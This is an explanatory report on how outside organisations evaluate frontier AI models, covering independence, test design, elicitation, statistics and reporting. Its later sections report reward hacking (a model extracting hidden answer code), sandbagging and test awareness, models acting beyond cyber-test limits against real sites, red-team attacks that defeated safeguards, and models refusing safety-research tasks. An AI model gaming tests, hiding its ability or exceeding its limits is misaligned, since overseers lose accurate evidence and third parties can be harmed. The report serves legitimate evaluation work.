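# Third-party evaluation of AI models: practice, design, law and policy

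## What is a third-party evaluation, and who carries it out?

A third-party evaluation is a test of an AI model by people who neither built the model nor work for the company that did. Most of these tests are of large general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The few companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. They test their own models before release and usually publish some of the results in a report called a system card. Outsiders have tested early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4, released in 2023, and other developers now have similar arrangements.

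In a typical test, evaluators give the model a set of questions or a staged scenario and score what it does. Some tests measure abilities that can be dangerous, such as hacking or laboratory biology. Others check for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody asked the model to do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that the results can lead a developer to add safeguards or delay a release. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes laws on outside checking, told NPR that the field consists of only a few dozen organizations worldwide. In September 2026 six large companies signed a White House document pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, so demand is likely to grow.

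### Evaluation, assessment, audit and red teaming

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluation" for one particular test and "assessment" for a wider judgment on whether the evidence supports a claim. For example, a set of virology questions put to a model is an evaluation. If someone reads the scores, inspects the safeguards, interviews staff and then concludes that the model is safe to release, that is an assessment.

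An audit is an assessment against stated criteria, such as a law, a technical standard or the company's own safety policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes it as a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives others assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standard. The paper uses "evaluation" more broadly than OpenAI does, for any measurement of a model or the organization behind it, so readers have to check how a given report uses the word. Red teaming is testing by people who try to make a system fail or misbehave, for example by looking for a phrasing that gets past its refusals.

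A developer's own staff, a contractor, or a group with no tie to the developer can do any of this work. A contractor differs from an independent evaluator in how much control the developer keeps. In the contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the outside tester is a "Supplier" and needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy, and that no payment depends on the result.

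Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define independence more strictly in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. Under their definition, independent evaluators choose their methods, interpret their results and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers. They can also repeat their tests and sustain their work over time. That is hard when the developer holds most of the relevant information. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. Most outside tests of unreleased models therefore fall between contract work and full independence.

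### The model, the system and the company

A model is a trained network, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. A system is the model plus the software around it, including its standing instructions, memory, tools, and filters on inputs and outputs. Both come from a company, which has staff, computers, security and rules for deciding what to release. Some risks are visible at only one of these levels.

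Knowledge of dangerous biology is a property of the underlying model. The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to fix problems in complex virology lab work. When it came out, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Those figures are now out of date. SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, reports that frontier models have passed human-expert baselines. Someone who tests only the public product may miss this knowledge, because the product declines to answer and a refusal gets the same score as not knowing. Evaluators therefore ask for helpful-only versions, which developers train to answer every request.

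A system can be dangerous even when its model looks safe in isolation. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window but contributes to harm once software lets it call one tool after another over a long task. Switching on a new tool or loosening a filter changes the risk even though the model stays the same. Auditors have been slow to address this. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 AI audits that treated the fit between components as central. Even in those audits, few measures targeted the risks of integration itself. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of a public employment agency, follows real cases through the whole recruitment process and measures how much a test of the model alone would have missed.

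Theft is the standard example at company level. A developer can protect its public service well and still leave its stored weights exposed, and a thief who copies them can run the model without any safeguards. No test of the product would reveal that weakness. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers. They use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one part of it, typically the flagship model. The timing of tests can cause the same mistake. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught the recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, because it arose much earlier in development.

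Most outsiders test models, partly because this gives such direct evidence. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates model-level audits as the best source on dangerous abilities, but also as the most expensive kind and the quickest to go out of date, since people keep inventing new attacks. Audits of governance are cheaper and their findings last longer, but as of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

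### Who the evaluators are

The best-known evaluator is probably METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of them. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in human working time, for an agent to finish it at a given level of reliability. METR has also begun to make assessments at the company level. Its Frontier Risk Report, described in METR's *Why donate?*, is a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

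Apollo Research specializes in studying scheming, its term for an AI system covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It worked under a nonprofit until January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) explained that a nonprofit could not scale to meet the growing demand for its work. It now has investors and a product that monitors coding agents. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds open tools for looking inside models, such as an interface that shows which artificial neurons are active as a model answers.

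Other evaluators specialize in one kind of risk. SecureBio tests models' biological knowledge and skill. It keeps some of its questions private, and its own rules bar developers from cutting unfavorable findings from its reports. Irregular, a security firm, measures how well models can attack computer systems. Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break models' safeguards.

Governments run the largest teams. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while Apollo Research and METR have perhaps 15 to 50 people each. UK AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less money. Both government bodies have tested models before release. In one exercise, UK AISI's red team found a single attack method that got OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious hacking request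 in the test set.

Commercial auditors have long certified companies' ordinary computer security but are new to frontier AI. In September 2026, Anthropic brought in the consulting firm Accenture to work inside the company with access like an employee's. Academics have been auditing algorithms for much longer, often with access only to the public product.

Academics share that position with independent researchers who test released products without an invitation. These researchers have the least access and risk losing their accounts, since some tests break the terms of use. But they are best able to test a company's defenses against abuse, such as its monitoring of suspicious accounts, because they get no special treatment.

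### Three ways OpenAI uses outsiders

OpenAI sorts its outside assessments into three forms, and the distinction is useful for other companies too.

- **Independent evaluation.** Outside teams apply their own methods to an early version of a model. Before the release of GPT-5, several groups tested areas such as long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. OpenAI gave some of them versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the model's reasoning traces, the intermediate steps it writes before it answers.
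- **Methodology review.** Here the outsiders check the developer's experiments and run none of their own. OpenAI used this form for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The worry was that a malicious user might retrain it for biological or cyber attacks, so OpenAI did such retraining itself to find the worst case. Reviewers spent several weeks on the methods and results. OpenAI changed parts of the process on their advice and published reasons for the suggestions it turned down.
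- **Expert probing.** Specialists try out the model on work they know. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel made up its own biology scenarios, ran them on a helpful-only model and scored how much the answers would help an expert compared with a novice. OpenAI keeps this apart from red teaming, because the experts judge usefulness and do not attack a particular safeguard.

A methodology review gives weaker assurance than an independent test because the reviewers depend on evidence that the developer produced. OpenAI's defense is that few organizations outside the major labs have the equipment and skill to retrain a large model at that scale.

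### Outside or in-house?

The usual reason for wanting outside evaluators is that developers have a conflict of interest. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) on the idea that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) put it. Brundage and colleagues describe how a developer's gain from an early release can put pressure on its safety staff to narrow a test or sign off too soon. They add that outsiders bring skills the company lacks and raise doubts its teams have stopped voicing. An evaluator who works with several developers can also use what they learn at one to help another.

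Outside evaluation also matters for trust, because customers, insurers and the public cannot check a safety claim that rests on confidential evidence, and they have reason to discount the company's word for it. Several people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* work for evaluation organizations, which would gain from the policy the paper recommends. But there is evidence that outside testing finds faults, since UK AISI and CAISI identified safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers fixed before launch.

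One argument for in-house testing is that a company's staff know how they trained the model and can examine any version of it at any time. They are also available when the schedule is tight. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, while an outside evaluator often gets 10 to 14 days' notice, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities. Giving more people access to weights or unreleased models also increases the risk of a leak. Outside tests can go wrong in other ways too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models with lowered safeguards had acted beyond the intended limits of cyber tests at two outside testers.

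Much of the in-house advantage comes from access and advance notice, which developers could share. Infrastructure is harder to share, and the security concern is legitimate. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes nine criteria for deciding whether a government, a contractor, a grant-funded third party or the company itself should develop each evaluation.

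### Where the evaluators are

Most evaluators work in a few rich countries. Evaluators set up the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards, and all eight founding members are in the United States or the United Kingdom. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. According to Adan and colleagues, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among evaluators. The ten people interviewed for that study worked in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Canada.

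Adan and colleagues studied what happens when poorer countries do take part, by examining three joint tests by an international network of ten government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, first annotated answers in Kiswahili and later wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but no document shows it running a model. The same is true of Canada, so national income cannot be the whole explanation. The records do not show whether either country wanted a different role.

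The same researchers studied twelve African evaluation projects. Only two, one in Uganda and one in South Africa, had what the researchers call high independence, and both controlled their own computing resources. The researchers concede that this link is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run tests as part of independence. None of the twelve combined dedicated computers, a permanent team and a mandate of several years. The imbalance may also affect the quality of the results. In the joint test of AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network, and Kenya's tasks were scored with tools that other countries had built.

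## How is an evaluation done, from the question to the report?

Most third-party evaluations follow roughly the same steps. The evaluators state a claim, define what they will measure, choose or build tests and fix a procedure. They then work out how to get the model's best performance, run the tests, look for faults, check the scoring and write a report.

Three guides from 2026 describe these steps. The first is NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. NIST announced it in January in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes the draft's main audience as technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI. OpenAI followed in May with its playbook. The third is *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The ten government institutes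 that ran the joint tests described earlier completed it in July. It builds on the NIST draft and addresses third-party evaluators directly.

The Network's guide covers only automated tests that use existing questions. It leaves out building new tests, testing agents, red teaming and interpreting results. To cover these subjects, evaluators currently have to combine OpenAI's playbook with separate research. The institutes plan to look at agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

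### From a claim to a set of tests

The question "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. An evaluator could instead ask whether the model can break into a web server with a specified set of tools and no human help. It also helps to ask who will use the answer and which results would change their decision. If no result would change the decision, the test is probably not worth running.

The next step is to define the ability in measurable terms. The Network calls this the measurement construct and advises evaluators to say what it leaves out and to measure its parts separately. Breaking into a server, for example, involves finding a flaw and then writing code to exploit it. If evaluators give credit only for a completed break-in, a model that finds every flaw but cannot exploit them scores zero, the same as a model that finds nothing.

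Then the evaluator looks for tests that fit. Many are public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The Network recommends reading some of the questions by hand, because a benchmark can cover less than its name suggests. The tests also need to be hard enough, because a benchmark can't separate models that all get nearly everything right. UK AISI has this problem with its set of short hacking tasks, the longest of which takes a person 12 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest ones, so UK AISI cannot use the tasks to find where those models would start to fail.

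Question writers' difficulty ratings are a poor guide to how hard a question is for models. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its work on statistics, reports only a weak relationship between the two for 22 models tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

When no existing test is suitable, evaluators write their own tasks. This avoids contamination, where a model has already seen the answers, but new tasks often have faults. OpenAI lists wrong answer keys, missing files, unreliable tools and scoring rules that depend on details left out of the instructions. Someone other than the task's writer should therefore try each task before a model does.

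Automated tests do not suit every question. According to Smith's (2026) summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the NIST draft recommends them for structured tasks with answers that people can verify and that stay the same over time. They work less well for subjective tasks or for work that a person and a model do together.

### Three claims, three setups

The evaluator now has to decide the protocol, which is every detail of how the test will run. It covers the wording of the prompts, the model's settings, the scoring and the harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model). Ideally, evaluators write the protocol down and have it reviewed before they start, so that they cannot adjust it later to get a result they like.

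OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim and recommends a different setup for each.

**What is the most this model can do?** The evaluator should use the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have. If the harness is missing something the model needs, the score will be too low. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which replaces older parts of a long session with a summary so that the model can keep working. These tests often use helpful-only versions of the model, so that refusals do not lower the score.

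To find out whether one model is better than another, evaluators should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for both. METR's time-horizon estimates work this way, with a shared set of tasks and a few standard harnesses. When METR added tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and tested models again, because a difference in scores could otherwise have come from the new software.

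To test whether a model's safeguards hold, the evaluator leaves them on and attacks them as hard as the relevant attacker could. For UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5, the testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted the attack pattern into each turn of the conversation. A test with only simple prompts would have supported only the much narrower claim that the safeguards stop unskilled users. OpenAI adds that a test can overstate the danger if it gives the attacker an unrealistic budget.

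The first two aims can conflict. An identical setup makes a comparison fair in one sense, but it may suit one model better than another. The Network handles this by keeping the scoring identical in every case and letting the prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do. OpenAI would label the result a comparison of systems under different optimized setups, so that nobody mistakes it for a controlled comparison of models.

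Even an equal budget can distort a comparison. UK AISI long capped its hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). That kept its results comparable over time, but newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a low cap hides part of their advantage over older ones. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that progress over the past year was about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The best remedy is probably to compare models at several matched budgets, as McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues recommend in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

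### Drawing out the model's ability

A confusing instruction or a low reasoning-effort setting can make a capable model look weak. Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out the ability being tested, mostly by trial and error.

The main danger is tuning the setup on the same questions that will produce the final score. Some changes help only with the quirks of those particular questions, so the score rises although the model would do no better on new ones. The Network calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets:

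- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out by hand
- a tuning set of 70–80% of the questions, for improving prompts and settings
- an evaluation set of the remaining 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the setup is final

For a benchmark of 200 questions, that could mean sets of 5, 145 and 50 questions. The percentages are a starting point, and the Network notes that a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

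Evaluators should keep a record of what they tried and rejected, because readers cannot otherwise tell how hard they looked for the model's best performance. They should also note which company's computers ran the model, because providers sometimes run the same model with less precise numbers or a shorter memory, which can weaken it without any visible error. Evaluators can check for this quickly by comparing some early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

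### What a larger budget does to the score

For tasks with many steps, the number of tokens a model is allowed to use can matter as much as the prompt. OpenAI reports that UK AISI raised this limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in tests on its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practicing attacks. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit.

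Such a score is a lower bound on the model's ability, because a few of the runs that the evaluators stopped would have succeeded with more tokens. It shows that the model can do at least this well with this harness, but not how much further it would improve. A report should therefore give the score as performance at 100 million tokens, not as the model's limit.

Low token budgets affect long tasks most. For each task, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks needed millions, and the trend implies that a week of work would need billions. One of the institute's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. For the best current models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to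 50 million tokens raised the estimated time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14.

Giving a model more tokens does not always help. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with far larger token budgets than published tests typically use. They let the models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. They then measured the average gain over the typical budget.

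| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | computer tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
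| HealthBench | medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. Evaluators already use large budgets for the two software benchmarks, so the small gains there do not mean that budget is irrelevant. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens on them raised performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, the usual budget is small, but the models stopped improving within it.

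Feedback seems to explain part of the pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and only 9 when they did not. Whether to give such feedback depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. Feedback is realistic in a hacking test, because a hacker can usually see whether an attack worked. It is less realistic in a test of medical questions, because someone asking one usually isn't told whether the answer is right.

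Because attempts cost money, evaluators can also report the expected cost of a successful attack. Suppose an attack works in 10% of attempts and each attempt costs $50. The expected cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so $50 / 0.10 = $500. Most criminals could afford that, though a 10% success rate may sound reassuring. The $500 is an average, and ten attempts give only a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Reaching 90% takes 22 attempts.

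This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If the 10% comes from a model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, more attempts won't raise its success rate. Evaluators have to look at the results for each task to tell these cases apart.

### Running the test and checking the grader

A full run can be expensive, so evaluators first run a few questions to check that everything works. They save complete logs of what the model received, wrote and did, and record the exact versions of the model and the test code. A person reading the logs can often quickly see that the model misread the instructions or that a tool kept crashing, which an average score cannot show.

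The Network advises reading failed and unusual runs in particular. Some failures are refusals or formatting errors, and some runs count as successes only because the model found the answer online or changed the test meant to check its work. Evaluators also look for signs that the model detected that it was being tested or deliberately performed below its ability. When there are too many logs to read, they can use another model to search them, as long as people check a sample of both the logs it flags and those it doesn't.

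Evaluators also need to check the scoring. A program can verify that code runs or that a number is correct, but evaluators often use a language model to grade longer answers against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer contains. To check the model's grades, people score a representative sample of the same answers, ideally without seeing those grades, and the evaluators count how often the two sets of scores agree.

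Overall agreement is not enough, because accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones affect scores differently. If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, a model that gets 60% right would score 61%, since the errors nearly cancel out, but a model that gets 20% right would score 27%. This shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 34, and adding more questions would not help. Evaluators can correct the scores by estimating both error rates from the human-scored sample.

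Faulty answer keys cause similar problems. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some models had looked overconfident because the key marked their correct answers as wrong. When the university's researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly all the models scored better at predicting their own success.

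### How much a score can show

A score on 200 questions is an estimate, because another 200 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to measure this uncertainty. If each answer is either right or wrong, p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

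and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score. For 60% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The interval is 60% plus or minus about 7 points, so roughly 53% to 67%. If the evaluators had kept only 50 questions for the final test, as in the three-way split above, the margin would be about 14 points. Careful elicitation therefore has a price when the benchmark is small.

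The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one such test.

The width of the interval also depends on what the score is supposed to represent. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The interval above is for the wider range. The interval for the exact questions is narrower, because the only uncertainty is whether the model would answer them differently next time. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when there isn't good evidence that one is better on the wider range.

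**Comparing two models** takes more questions than people tend to expect. Suppose one model would get 60% right and the other 65%, and each answers its own random set of questions. The evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of questions per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

or roughly 1,500. Many benchmarks are much smaller than that.

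Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison much more precise. The same questions tend to be hard for both, so evaluators can compare scores question by question and remove that shared variation. If the correlation between the models' scores is 0.5, about 730 questions are enough. This is also why the models' separate intervals are only a rough guide. They may overlap even when the question-by-question comparison shows a real difference.

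Asking each question several times reduces the uncertainty from randomness in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so five answers to each of 200 questions do not count as 1,000 questions. In Miller's example, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

Repeated runs also show whether an agent fails predictably, and the Princeton University researchers want NIST to make this check a basic requirement. An agent that always fails on the same 30% of tasks has the same average score as one that fails unpredictably 30% of the time. Users can learn to avoid the tasks that the first agent fails, but they can't predict when the second will fail. The researchers ran each task five times with 14 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy in models released between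 early 2024 and late 2025.

A test with **zero failures** needs a different formula, because the usual one gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Suppose a safeguard blocks all 300 attacks in a test. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the test is good evidence that the rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

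A rate just under 1% could still mean thousands of failures in a service that receives a million such requests. The result also applies only to attacks like the 300 in the test. A determined attacker will keep trying new ones, which is why evaluators also use red teams.

### Tests that need people

Automated tests measure what a model produces, but evaluators need people to determine whether the output is good by professional standards or whether it would help someone do something they could not do before.

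In expert probing, specialists can ask follow-up questions and use their own judgment. A virologist may notice that a protocol sounds right but leaves out the step where beginners usually fail, even if nobody thought to put that step in a rubric. But experts are expensive, try only a few cases and do not always agree. Two experts may also choose such different problems that their results are hard to compare. Evaluators can reduce this problem by agreeing on some scenarios beforehand and having more than one expert score the same answers.

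A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers recruit people, often novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets the model and the other gets what people would normally use, such as an internet search. Both groups attempt the same task, and the difference in their success is the uplift. A model that scores high on an automated test may still provide no uplift, because novices may ask the wrong questions, miss a mistake or lack the manual skill to follow good advice.

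Precise results are expensive in an uplift trial because the sample consists of people. If 30% of the control group would succeed and the model raised that to 50%, the formula above gives about 90 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a smaller effect takes many more people, so a trial with 20 people per group that finds no significant difference is weak evidence of safety. Trials also take time to organize, and the model may be out of date by the time the results appear, so it makes sense to run automated tests first and save uplift trials for abilities that look worrying.

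### What the report contains and what it leaves out

A reader should be able to tell from the report what the evaluators tested, how they did it and how far the result goes. The Canadian government's contribution, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, comes from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada and largely agrees with OpenAI's playbook on the contents:

- **Claim:** what the evaluation was designed to show, and for which users or uses
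- **System:** the model version, settings, tools, harness and safeguards
- **Tasks:** what they cover, who made them and when, in which languages, and whether they are public
- **Scoring:** the rule or rubric, any model that did the grading, and how well it agreed with people
- **Budget:** tokens, attempts, time and cost, and whether performance was still rising at the end
- **Elicitation:** what the evaluators tried in order to get the model's best performance
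- **Uncertainty:** the number of questions and runs, with intervals
- **Validity checks:** how many results involved refusals, cheating or signs that the model recognized the test, and what the evaluators did about them
- **Interests:** the evaluators' relationship with the developer

The conclusion should claim no more than the test supports. For example, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a cyber range built around the computers that control industrial equipment. UK AISI wrote that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range.

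ISED recommends openness by default, with three exceptions. The first is hazardous test material, such as detailed questions and answers about making weapons. Evaluators can instead describe how they wrote and checked the questions, and perhaps include harmless examples. The second is methods for getting past safeguards, because publishing them would give attackers instructions. The third is ordinary test questions, which lose their value once developers have trained models on them.

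Evaluators can give different readers different versions of the report. The developer may need the full details of an attack to fix the weakness, and a government institute can receive sensitive material under controls. The public version can leave out the attack but include how often it worked and under what conditions.

How many ordinary questions to hold back is still debated. ISED favors holding back a large proportion, because a developer could use even a partial release to generate similar training questions. Private questions are also a useful check, because a model that does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones has probably seen the public ones before. But outsiders cannot find mistakes in questions they never see, so an evaluator who keeps most of a test private should have another trusted group check the questions and the answer key.

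## How can a test mislead, or do harm itself?

A careful evaluation can still give the wrong answer. The score may be too high because the model got credit without using the ability being tested, or too low because something stopped the model from showing that ability. In tests of conduct, the model may also detect the test and behave differently. A test can also do harm outside the laboratory. In 2026, several models under evaluation acted against real people and websites.

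### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by a shortcut, such as exploiting a bug in the scoring program, instead of doing the task. It makes a model look more capable than it is, and METR's time horizon shows by how much.

To measure a time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its hundred or more software tasks and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. The model's chance on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always solved about a third, always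 failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find runs that may involve reward hacking, and several people then review them. The first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, and OpenAI reports that it fell to about 6 once METR excluded the successes that came from reward hacking.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, the same correction no longer gave a usable answer. METR had unusually deep access, including the model's unedited reasoning, a version without guardrails and information about incidents inside OpenAI. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs:

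| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

None of these treatments is satisfactory. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, so the estimate may be too low. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. The two higher figures are also well above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its current tasks unreliable for any model. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

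METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's own evidence. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might reduce cheating.

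### Refusals

Refusals make a model look less capable, because they normally count as failures. Testing a helpful-only model avoids most of this problem, but evaluators do not always get access to one.

Suppose a model solves 90 of 200 tasks, fails 50 and refuses 60. Its score is 45% if refusals count as failures and 64% if the evaluators leave them out. The second figure may overstate the model's ability, because it may have refused the hardest tasks. The evaluators know only that the model would have solved between 45% and 75% of the 200 tasks if it had attempted them all.

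Evaluators can also learn little from a test when a model refuses the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no cases, but two Claude models often refused the research tasks. Refusing a task is not sabotage, but it leaves evaluators with little evidence of what the model would have done had it agreed.

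### Contamination

Contamination raises scores, whether the model saw the answers in training or finds them online during the test. OpenAI suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before starting it. Evaluators also have to keep their private tasks from leaking. When METR tests a model whose weights are public, it looks for a hosting company that will not keep any of the data.

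A developer can also raise a score without seeing the exact questions. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that an early version of METR's test had only 14 tasks in one important range of task lengths, and that descriptions of the wider pool of tasks were public. A company could train its model on similar work, such as hacking contests, and raise its measured time horizon without a matching improvement on other work. The post offers no proof that any company did so, and METR has since added more tasks. But the same argument applies to any small test whose subject matter is public, even if the answers are secret.

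### Broken tasks

Faulty tasks usually lower a model's score, but some raise it, for example when the solution is still in the project's history and the model can look it up. Evaluators can't assume that these errors cancel out, or that they affect every model equally, because a stronger model is more likely to find an accidental shortcut.

AISI's cyber range Zero Energy simulates the well-defended network of a research company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration error let the model reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Astra models' results still show a strong ability to attack the inner network, but they are weaker evidence that the models could carry out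 the whole attack from outside the network.

### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. It might do this if a high score would lead to something that conflicts with one of its goals, and evaluators would then underestimate its ability. Evaluators can test for sandbagging by giving the model a reason to do badly and checking whether its score drops.

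Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in a situation where the model understood that high scores might lead the developer to block its release or train the ability out of it. According to OpenAI, the model scored 100% on both versions of one test and 99.6% on another. However, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the reasoning traces that the model suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. These signs appeared in 52% of the samples with the incentive to score low and in none of the comparison samples.

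The scores are good evidence that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag in this test. They are much weaker evidence about what it would do if it believed the threat was real, because in half the samples it may have answered correctly because that was the safe response to an obvious test. The incentive itself probably made the test obvious, given the 0% in the comparison samples. The model also answered correctly in nearly all the samples without visible suspicion, which is somewhat reassuring, although a model can suspect something without writing it down.

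A model's awareness of being tested can distort the results in either direction. The model may behave worse than it would in reality if it thinks its surroundings are fake, since nobody would get hurt, or better if it thinks someone is testing its conduct.

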